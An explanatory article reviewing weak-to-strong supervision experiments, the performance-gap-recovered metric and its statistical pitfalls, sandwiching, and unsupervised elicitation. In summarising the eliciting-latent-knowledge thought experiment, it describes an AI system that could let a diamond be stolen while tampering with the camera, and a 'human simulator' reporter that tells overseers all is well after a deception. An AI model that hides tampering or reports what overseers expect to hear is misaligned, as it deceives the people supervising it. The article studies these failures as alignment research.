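# Metrics for judging alignment progress in weak-to-strong supervision experiments

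## The experiment and the two questions asked of it

Weak-to-strong supervision is an experimental method in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Experimenters train a capable model on answers from a less capable one, some of them wrong, and measure how well the capable model then performs. The less capable model stands in for a human supervising a system that is better than they are at the task, a situation many AI researchers expect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at OpenAI. Researchers usually summarize the outcome in a single score, and what that score indicates about alignment depends a good deal on how they run the experiment.

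### Why people may be unable to check the work

AI assistants learn partly from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard procedure, people compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a separate model, the reward model, on these choices to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people cannot tell a good response from a bad one, their mistakes pass into the reward model and from there into the assistant.

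Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. They argue that people could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), Anthropic treats this situation as fairly close because models already write vast amounts of code. It warns that if models come to write millions of lines that people cannot understand, it could become very hard to tell whether they are acting as intended.

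This problem is hard to study because researchers cannot score an experiment when nobody can check the answers. They therefore need a setting in which the experimenter can check answers that the supervisor cannot reliably judge.

### The sandwich

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) had earlier made a similar proposal, starting from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued whatever text it received as a random internet user might. Getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has is called elicitation. Cotra also asked how a person who knows less medicine than the model could tell whether it was doing its best.

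Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. In a coding project, for example, researchers first fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, focused set of data) to write short functions, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. Then they try to reach the same performance using a process that people who cannot code could carry out. She sketched similar projects for long answers to questions in economics or physics, and for translation between English and French by people who barely know one of the two languages.

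Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They use "scalable oversight" to mean supervision that stays reliable even after models reach and pass human ability. The non-experts try to align the model with whatever tools they like, but they may not use any help from the experts, including material the experts wrote beforehand. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, they stop, and the experts compare the result with a model aligned under the experts' own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the strategy and repeat the cycle, hoping to find a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them.

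The protocol depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. For Bowman and colleagues, a system is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, is enough to make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked to do the task. A low score can therefore come from a lack of capability or from misalignment, and telling which requires a comparison with how the same model performs with good supervision.

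That reference point is expensive, and Bowman and colleagues left the experts out of the first experiment under the protocol. They used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key instead. The key let them measure whether people did better with the model's help than without it, but they acknowledged that relying on it made it harder to measure the best performance an expert could have drawn from the model.

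### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching. It keeps a lower and an upper reference point but replaces the non-experts with a small model and the experts with an answer key. Experiments go quickly because there are no human participants to recruit and instruct, and researchers can repeat them with any pair of models on any task that has known answers.

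The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. The experiment used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best next move. The third used the kind of preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. For this task, models were trained as reward models and scored on how often they picked the response that people preferred. The researchers did not go on to train an assistant using these reward models.

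For each task they carried out three training runs.

The first run produces the weak supervisor, the less capable model whose answers will serve as training data. For the language tasks, the researchers split the dataset in half, keeping related items, such as questions about the same passage, together. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half with the true labels (the correct answers), then had it answer the items in the second half to produce the weak labels. Because the small model never saw the correct answers to these items, its mistakes are those it makes on unfamiliar material, and they reflect what is difficult for a small model rather than random error. The weak labels are probabilities ("70 per cent yes") for the language and preference tasks and single moves for chess.

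In the second run, a larger model, the strong student, trains only on the weak labels, never on the true ones. Nothing in its training indicates which labels are wrong, and in the simplest version of the experiment the training procedure rewards it for matching all of them.

In the third run, the researchers fine-tune the same strong model on true labels, without the weak training, for comparison. Its score is called the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues say the ceiling intuitively represents everything the strong model knows about the task.

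A student trained to copy its supervisor might still outperform that supervisor through elicitation, meaning that training draws out abilities the student already has. A model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned a good deal about whether code does what someone asked for. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities is wanted, and labels with some mistakes might do that well enough.

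The experiment uses true labels to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score every model's test results. Scoring carries a risk, because researchers who try many training methods and keep the one that scores best let the true labels influence the student indirectly, even though it never trains on them. The usual safeguard is to hold out some data from both training and the choice of method. Burns and colleagues say that they checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, but that they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks.

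In the situation that the experiment imitates, there would be no true labels. Cotra had already pointed out, when discussing sandwiching, that once a model is better than every human at a task, there is no reference model trained on correct answers to compare it with. She guessed that techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments stood a good chance of still working on models better than every human. Weak-to-strong experiments rely on the same guess.

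Wen, Qiu and colleagues still used this design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), with two small open models, one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with four billion. They trained the weak teacher and the strong student on separate data, kept further data for testing, and again used a student trained on true labels as the upper reference.

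### An everyday version

Suppose a garden centre hires a botanist to sort its stock into plants for sun and plants for shade. The manager explains the job by handing over a few trays of pots he has already tagged. He is not an expert and goes by leaf colour, dark for shade and pale for sun, which works for most of the stock but not all of it.

The manager is the weak supervisor, his tags are the weak labels, and the botanist is the strong student. She already knows botany, so she needs the tags only to find out how the shop wants the pots sorted, which could just as well be by family, height or flowering season. If she works out that the tags are about light, and then sorts each plant by the light it needs, the tags have elicited what she already knew. The true labels are what the plants actually need. The strong ceiling is how well the same botanist would sort if she had learned the job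 from correctly tagged trays, though she would still get some pots wrong.

### Recovered ability and learned task

One question is how much of the botanist's ability the manager's tags brought out. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which divides the student's improvement over the supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the manager gets 70 of 100 test pots right, and the botanist gets 85 after training on the manager's trays and 95 after training on correct ones, she has recovered 15 of a possible 25 points. Her PGR is 0.6.

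The other question is what the botanist thought her job was. She may be sorting plants by the light they need, or she may be predicting which tag the manager would have put on each pot. For most of the stock, both approaches give the same tag. They differ on the dark-leaved plants that need full sun. A botanist sorting by light writes "sun", while one predicting the manager's tags writes "shade", though she may know the plant will suffer.

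*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this distinction in a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system has a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to add a "reporter", a component that draws on the prediction model's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

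People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" puts what the prediction model has computed into human terms. If the prediction model tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The "human simulator" uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When the human labels are correct, both reporters give identical answers, so training doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ after a successful deception, when the translator reports the theft but the simulator reports that all is well.

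Mistakes in the labels are the part of the argument most relevant to weak-to-strong experiments. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human ever labels a case wrongly, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not. They set this problem aside for most of their analysis, but it can't be ignored in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the labels contain mistakes by design. A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly would fit its training data better than one that did the task perfectly.

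The hoped-for outcome is intended generalisation, in which the student does the task the supervisor meant, even where the supervisor's labels are wrong. The student can still make mistakes, because a direct translator passes on whatever the model has worked out, including its errors. PGR therefore cannot settle the second question.

Two students, Ruth and Owen, learn from the manager's trays. Both sort 85 pots out of 100 correctly, so both have a PGR of 0.6. All 15 of Ruth's errors repeat the manager's mistakes. Owen corrects all 30 of the manager's mistakes but gets 15 pots wrong that the manager had sorted correctly. Their agreement with the manager, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is 85 per cent for Ruth and 55 per cent for Owen. The error-copying rate, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats, is 50 per cent for Ruth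 and zero for Owen. A conflict test would be a more direct check. It uses only items where the intended answer differs from the one favoured by the flawed labels, which here means plants whose leaf colour is misleading. Ruth would get about half of them wrong.

The difference matters most where no answer key exists. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike, who worked on the OpenAI experiment, describes the eventual use as training a model on questions people can answer, in the hope that it learns the concept of truth and applies it to questions they cannot. He calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of taking it. If the model has instead learned "what people would say", it will answer the hard questions as people would have.

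These experiments may make both questions look easier than they will be. Burns and colleagues name two differences from the real problem. Their models' pretraining text already contained a great deal of human work on similar tasks, so the ability that the weak labels had to elicit was readily accessible. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to elicit. Also, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, but today's models have had little chance to learn how a smaller model behaves. The students in these experiments may therefore simulate their supervisors less readily than a future model would simulate human ones.

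## Performance gap recovered: the calculation and the results

Performance gap recovered combines three test scores: the weak supervisor's, the strong student's and the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues define it as a fraction:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Papers often give the result as a percentage, so the botanist's 0.6 in the garden centre would become 60 per cent.

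A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did only as well as its supervisor. A student scores 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly, but also if it corrects ten of the supervisor's mistakes and makes ten new ones. The score is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. It exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling, which can happen because the ceiling is only the result of another training run.

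A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about half right, so researchers sometimes rescale accuracy to make guessing count as zero. This rescaling doesn't change PGR, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Switching to a different kind of measure does change PGR.

### A better student with a lower score

A small experiment by Burns and colleagues makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The two students used DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using 40,000 photographs, then tested it on another 10,000.

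| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

The first student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, and the second gained 7.6 out of a possible 18.3. The second student is more accurate and improved more on its supervisor, but its PGR is lower because it had much more to gain.

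The second student is the better choice for labelling photographs, but it fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, while the first fell only 3.0 points short. PGR is useful for judging how much ability the weak labels failed to bring out. A higher PGR in a new paper may therefore reflect a different choice of models rather than a better training method.

### The results of 2023

In the main experiments, pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. With naive finetuning, which trains the student only on the weak labels, PGR was positive for almost every combination of task, supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues say it is not obvious why this should happen.

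On the 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On the preference data for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent.

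These trends matter as much as the levels because the experiment stands in for a future in which the gap between supervisor and student is wide. A PGR that falls as the student grows is a bad sign for that future. The task using preference data had the worst results, and it is the closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its basic form, would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

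The researchers then tried to improve PGR, and a different method worked best for each task. For chess, the weak model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. This "bootstrapping" raised PGR, especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preference data. For preference data, they first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which response people had preferred. That raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

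For the language tasks, the remedy was adding a term called the confidence loss to the training objective. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR across the tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, the study's best-known result.

The baseline in that comparison is less clear than the result. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues say that naive finetuning typically recovers about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 (a much older OpenAI model) supervises GPT-4, and that the confidence loss recovers nearly 80 per cent. The figure of about 25 per cent comes from their detailed results for the smallest supervisor. The loss added about 30 percentage points over the baseline in the introduction, or about 55 over the one in the detailed results.

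### How the confidence loss works

In naive finetuning, the weak label is the target for each item, and the training procedure penalises the student more the further its predicted probability is from that target. The confidence loss uses the same penalty (cross-entropy) but changes the target to a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer here is either 1 for yes or 0 for no, based on its current probability. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student learn from the weak labels what the task is before its own answers get more weight.

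Suppose the supervisor gives an item a 30 per cent chance of being a yes, while the student gives it 80 per cent. In naive finetuning the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's probability of "yes". At that α, the target for this item would be at least 0.75 whatever the weak label.

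The procedure needs a cut-off for turning probabilities into firm answers. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the items in each training batch count as a yes, which they could do because they had balanced the datasets beforehand. They consider this approach practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it does not suit mathematics problems that require a written solution.

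The loss strengthens the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it should help only when the student is usually right in its disagreements with the supervisor. The results broadly fit this. The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students and much better when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

### Replications on open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The group used the language datasets from the original study and a few others, 25 in all.

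EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item whose true answer is yes than to a randomly chosen item whose true answer is no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, ROC AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no, so the same three models can have a different PGR under each measure. On four datasets, all three models scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21 datasets.

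The confidence loss did less well. It beat naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that many times only about once in 75 attempts. EleutherAI's statistical tests, which also consider the size of each difference, gave weaker results (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079, where researchers usually look for less than 0.05). The loss must have reduced performance by a comparatively large amount on some of the five datasets where it did worse. EleutherAI also points out that the original study found little effect from the loss in the size range of EleutherAI's models.

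Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, re-ran both methods as baselines for their own method. Their student was Qwen-14B, and they used two supervisors of different strength. The three datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Naive student accuracy | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss |
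|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Naive finetuning again gave a positive PGR every time. The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made almost no difference in one, and left the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ with GPT-2. That student was right only about two thirds of the time under naive finetuning, so the loss may have reinforced many wrong answers. The SciQ rows show the same pattern as the photographs. With the better supervisor, the naive student was ten points more accurate, but its PGR was slightly lower.

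Results from other replications vary just as much. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a PGR above 1 when GPT-2-medium supervised the slightly larger GPT-2-large. But when the smallest GPT-2 supervised much larger students, making the supervisor more accurate did not improve the students. In 2026, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap with a four-billion-parameter student.

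Weak-to-strong generalisation also depends on the amount of pretraining. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of language model checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that this generalisation emerges in a phase transition as pretraining goes on.

The finding that students usually beat their supervisors has therefore held up well on language tasks. These replications have not reproduced the jump to nearly 0.8, but they do not refute it, because their students were far smaller than GPT-4.

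### Small gaps and noisy scores

PGR's denominator is the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so errors in the scores affect PGR more when that gap is small. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.025 if the gap is 40 points, but by 0.125 if the gap is 8 points.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to supervise one with 67 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. On 500 test problems, the supervisor scored 11.4 per cent, the naive student 16.8 per cent and the ceiling 19.6 per cent. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 8.2 points, or 41 problems. The student recovered 27 of them, for a PGR of 0.66.

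A different set of 500 problems would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that gets a share p of n problems right. For the naive student it is √(0.168 × 0.832/500), or about 1.7 percentage points. Dividing by the gap of 8.2 points gives a standard error of about 0.20 in PGR. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 0.26 to 1.06, so the test can hardly distinguish a student that recovered a quarter of the gap from one that recovered all of it.

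This calculation treats the supervisor's score and the ceiling as exact, although they come from the same 500 problems. If the errors in the three scores were independent, the standard error of PGR would be approximately

√(s² + (1 − PGR)² × w² + PGR² × c²) / gap

where s, w and c are the standard errors of the student's score, the weak score and the ceiling. For the naive student this comes to about 0.26.

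However, the errors are not independent, because all three models are scored on the same test problems. An unusually easy set of problems raises all three scores, so part of the error cancels out. Researchers can account for this with a paired bootstrap. They draw 500 problems at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculate all three scores and the PGR on that draw, and do this thousands of times to see how much the PGR varies. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), a study of a different training method, uses this kind of bootstrap to compare models before and after training.

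Pairing is particularly useful when researchers compare two training methods. Two of the students trained by Shi and colleagues scored 19.6 and 21.8 per cent, a difference of 11 problems. If they had been tested on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, more than the difference itself. On a shared test, only the problems that exactly one student solved contribute to the difference. Suppose there were 41 of these, 26 solved by the better student and 15 by the other. The standard error would then fall by half, to about 1.3 points, though the difference of 2.2 points would still not be significant by the usual standard.

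A larger test helps more reliably. Shi and colleagues retested 13 of their students, along with the supervisor and the ceiling, on 5,000 problems. Ten times as many problems should reduce the standard error by a factor of about three. For the student that scored 19.6 per cent, it fell from 1.8 points to 0.5. The gap was also wider on the larger test, at 10.8 points, so the standard error of this student's PGR fell from 0.22 to 0.05. Its PGR was exactly 1 on the small test and 0.76 on the large one.

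Twelve of the 13 students had a lower PGR on the 5,000-problem test than on the 500-problem test, and the number scoring above 1 fell from seven to three. The PGRs moved together partly because they are all calculated from the same supervisor and ceiling. On the larger test, the supervisor did two points worse and the ceiling model half a point better, which widened the gap between them. One student's PGR fell from 0.98 to 0.94 even though its accuracy rose from 19.4 to 19.48 per cent.

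Shi and colleagues conclude that the 500 problems can reliably replace the larger set. That is reasonable for the broad pattern, since their best students stayed near or above the ceiling, but the smaller set does not reliably identify the best student. Their highest PGR on this task in the main experiments, 1.27, came from the best of 20 settings, all scored on the same 500 problems. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky settings. On 5,000 problems, the same student had a PGR of 1.07, and a different student came first.

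### Repeated runs and medians

Training adds a second source of noise, which more test problems do not reduce. It involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different student, and the supervisor and ceiling vary in the same way.

Two recent studies of other kinds of training indicate the size of this effect. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), three runs of a 14-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.0 points on 500 MATH problems, depending on how long the model had been trained. *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.8 points on three other tasks. With a gap of 8.2 points, a standard deviation of one point in the student's accuracy corresponds to 0.12 in PGR, and 1.8 points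 to 0.22. The second study also retrained both sides of each comparison with the same three seeds, but made no claims of significance for individual comparisons because three runs were too few, so a weak-to-strong result from a single run calls for at least as much caution.

Researchers who test many tasks also have to combine the scores. Burns and colleagues used the median for their language tasks, which keeps a task with a tiny gap from distorting the result. If a supervisor scores 0.9992, the ceiling is 0.9993 and the student scores 0.9990, the student's PGR is −2 even though all three models are practically perfect. With four other tasks at a PGR of 0.4 each, the mean of the five is −0.08, while the median is still 0.4. EleutherAI dealt with the same problem by leaving out its four datasets with near-perfect scores.

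The median hides how much the tasks differ. In the original study, the confidence loss raised the median to nearly 0.8 but made results worse on some datasets. A developer who plans to rely on weak supervision for one particular task needs to know how well it works on that task, and the median of 22 others is a weak guide.

### Why some researchers report accuracy

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, calculated PGR but put it in an appendix and used plain accuracy in the main text. They found that the differences in PGR between supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights". Their results for naive finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, show why. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student, Llama2-70b, reached 42.4 per cent accuracy and a PGR of 0.22. With the stronger Mistral-7b as supervisor, the same student reached 61.3 per cent, but its PGR was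 only 0.15.

Yang and colleagues cite a PGR of −0.26 on MATH as evidence that naive finetuning is inadequate for difficult reasoning. The supervisor scored 11.6 per cent and the student 10.0 per cent on 500 problems, so the result rests on a difference of eight problems. These accuracies suggest a more modest conclusion, that the student gained nothing measurable from its supervisor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which repeated the original setup with newer open models, likewise used its own measure of how much the student gained. But accuracy alone can mislead in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, the student that scored 61.3 per cent had improved by only 1.8 points on its supervisor, which scored 59.5 per cent. The other student scored much lower but had improved on its supervisor by almost nine points.

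## The floor, the ceiling and the missing baselines

PGR places the student on a scale where the supervisor's score is 0 and the strong ceiling is 1. Both reference points come from particular training runs, so a researcher who trains either model differently gets a different PGR for the same student. Neither indicates what the strong model could do before it saw any weak labels, so PGR can be high even when those labels added nothing or did harm.

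### A ceiling from one training run

In practice, the ceiling is the performance a strong model reaches with one training method and one set of true labels, although Burns and colleagues describe it as everything the model knows. When they trained strong models on true labels for some of their language tasks, fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 82 per cent, while training only a simple classifier on its final layer gave 72 per cent.

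The form of the labels can matter even more. On GSM8K word problems, Shi and colleagues measured a ceiling of 80.4 per cent when the training answers included the working and 30.9 per cent when they gave only the final answer.

A low ceiling raises PGR by shrinking the gap the student has to close. In their main experiment on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to supervise the larger Llama 3 70B, which had only been pretrained. Naive finetuning gave a PGR of just 0.07. Their method has two stages. In the first, the supervisor answers each question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where enough of the ten answers agree. In the second, this student answers the discarded questions, and the ones it answers consistently join the training set for a fresh copy of the strong model.

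The best student trained this way scored 81.5 per cent, against 74.8 for the supervisor and 80.4 for the ceiling, so its PGR was 1.2. If a better training run on true labels had raised the ceiling to 85 per cent, the same student's PGR would have been 0.66.

A PGR above 1 means either that the ceiling is too low or that the difference is noise. Here the student solved 15 more of the 1,319 problems than the ceiling model did. Ten of the 24 settings that the researchers tried beat the ceiling, but all ten were measured against the same ceiling, so one unlucky training run of the ceiling model could explain them all. The comparison was also uneven, because the new method had 24 attempts and the ceiling had one reported score. The supervisor's worked solutions may also have been better teaching material than the ones used to train the ceiling model.

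The method clearly helped, since its best student scored six points higher than the naive student, and that difference does not depend on the ceiling. But a PGR of 1.2 does not show that the student used all of the strong model's capabilities.

### A supervisor that beats the ceiling

The scale is meaningless if the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024), Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B and scored higher than the ceiling model on two tests. It scored 89.4 per cent against 89.1 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 89.4 per cent against 86.5 on a set of questions about everyday ethics. Guo and Yang treated PGR as invalid in both cases and left it out.

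The formula would still have produced numbers, but with a negative gap, worse students get higher PGRs. On HellaSwag, the naive student scored 86.6 per cent, less than both its supervisor and the ceiling. Its PGR would have been −2.8 divided by −0.3, or about 9. Another student, trained only on the labels that the supervisor gave most consistently, scored 90.0 per cent and beat both the supervisor and the ceiling, but its PGR would have been −2.

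A larger or newer model is not necessarily stronger at every task. Guo and Yang trained the supervisor and the ceiling model on different parts of each dataset, as is usual in these experiments, so the comparison depends on the data each model received as well as on its ability. Before calculating PGR, researchers can check that the ceiling model clearly outperforms the supervisor. An average over many tasks can hide the tasks where it doesn't if the individual scores are not reported.

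### Raising the ceiling along with the student

Some training steps improve a model whether its labels are weak or true. One is generative finetuning, the extra training on conversation text that Burns and colleagues used for the preference data.

Suppose a supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 61 and the ceiling 70, for a PGR of 0.1. The extra step then raises the student to 63 and the ceiling to 72. The student's PGR is now 0.3 against the old ceiling and 0.25 against the new one. The two differ because the old ceiling omits the ability that the strong model gained from the extra step.

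This is why Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same step. PGR still improved, so the benefit did not come only from a better starting model. It also improved when they gave the supervisor the step too. But they note that people or stronger models had written some of the responses in the conversations, so the student may have learned something about good answers from the text alone.

The same adjustment makes sense for any step that does not depend on the weak labels, such as a better prompt, more pretraining or a longer search for good training settings. Otherwise, improvements from these steps count towards PGR as if they came from the weak labels.

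### What the weak labels added

Even with a good ceiling, PGR measures the student's progress from the supervisor's score, not from the student's own starting point. In the garden centre, the manager scored 70 out of 100, the botanist 85 and the ceiling 95, for a PGR of 0.6. Suppose the botanist would have sorted 90 pots correctly if the manager had asked her to separate the sun plants from the shade plants without showing her any trays. Her PGR is still 0.6, even though his tags made her sort five fewer pots correctly.

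Suppose instead that he wants the pots sorted by whether his regular customers buy them as gifts. Knowing botany doesn't help here, so without tags she would guess and get about 50 right. If the other three scores are the same as before, her PGR is again 0.6, but this time the tags help her sort 35 more pots correctly.

One remedy is to replace the manager's score in the formula with her score without tags. She then gets (85 − 90)/(95 − 90) = −1 for light and (85 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.78 for gifts.

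Something like the first case happened with the chess puzzles. The models' pretraining data included many games between good players. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to the position, in the same format as those games, so a model could attempt it zero-shot, without examples or further training, by continuing the game. Larger models did better zero-shot, and some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved zero-shot. In those cases the weak labels had suppressed ability the model already had. A PGR near zero, which was typical for the weakest chess supervisors, does not show this loss.

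Burns and colleagues suggest that the high PGRs on language tasks may partly reflect how easy it is to elicit the relevant knowledge. On seven of these tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no further training. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. If five examples are enough to get a model to do a task, getting it to do so with thousands of flawed labels is less impressive.

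The experiment with photographs does not have this weakness. Without AlexNet's labels, its students could only have guessed at the categories.

### Training with no labels at all

Zero-shot prompting can be too easy a baseline to beat, because a model may know how to do a task and still fail when prompted without examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that zero-shot accuracy on three standard tasks was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt. They developed a stronger baseline, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a model on labels it generated itself.

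ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the others, which it can do if all the labels follow one concept it has already learned, such as mathematical correctness. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search can end up giving every item the same label. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

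The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the model labels one more item or revises an earlier label, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

The results were very close to those from true labels. The model scored 77.0 per cent at judging whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, against 78.1 per cent with true labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 90.9 per cent, against 92.0 per cent with true labels.

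ICM is a demanding comparison for weak supervision because it is almost the same experiment without the supervisor. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak supervision. On a task where ICM nearly reaches the ceiling, a PGR of 0.9 from weak supervision may be no evidence that the weak labels were useful.

In one experiment with ICM, weak human labels gave worse results than no human labels. The task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Language models do this much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs and got 53.8 per cent right, barely better than guessing. ICM reached about 80 per cent accuracy, matching the result with true labels, while the same model prompted with the annotators' labels did clearly worse.

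The method has also worked on preference data, where PGR was lowest in the original study. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model scored this assistant as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

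*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the supervision in such methods to pretraining. The search for coherent labels uses no labels itself, but it relies on a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human text. The method should therefore fail when pretraining gives the model no reason to prefer the intended labels. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to that preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. As with the gift plants, someone has to specify the task, and even flawed labels could help.

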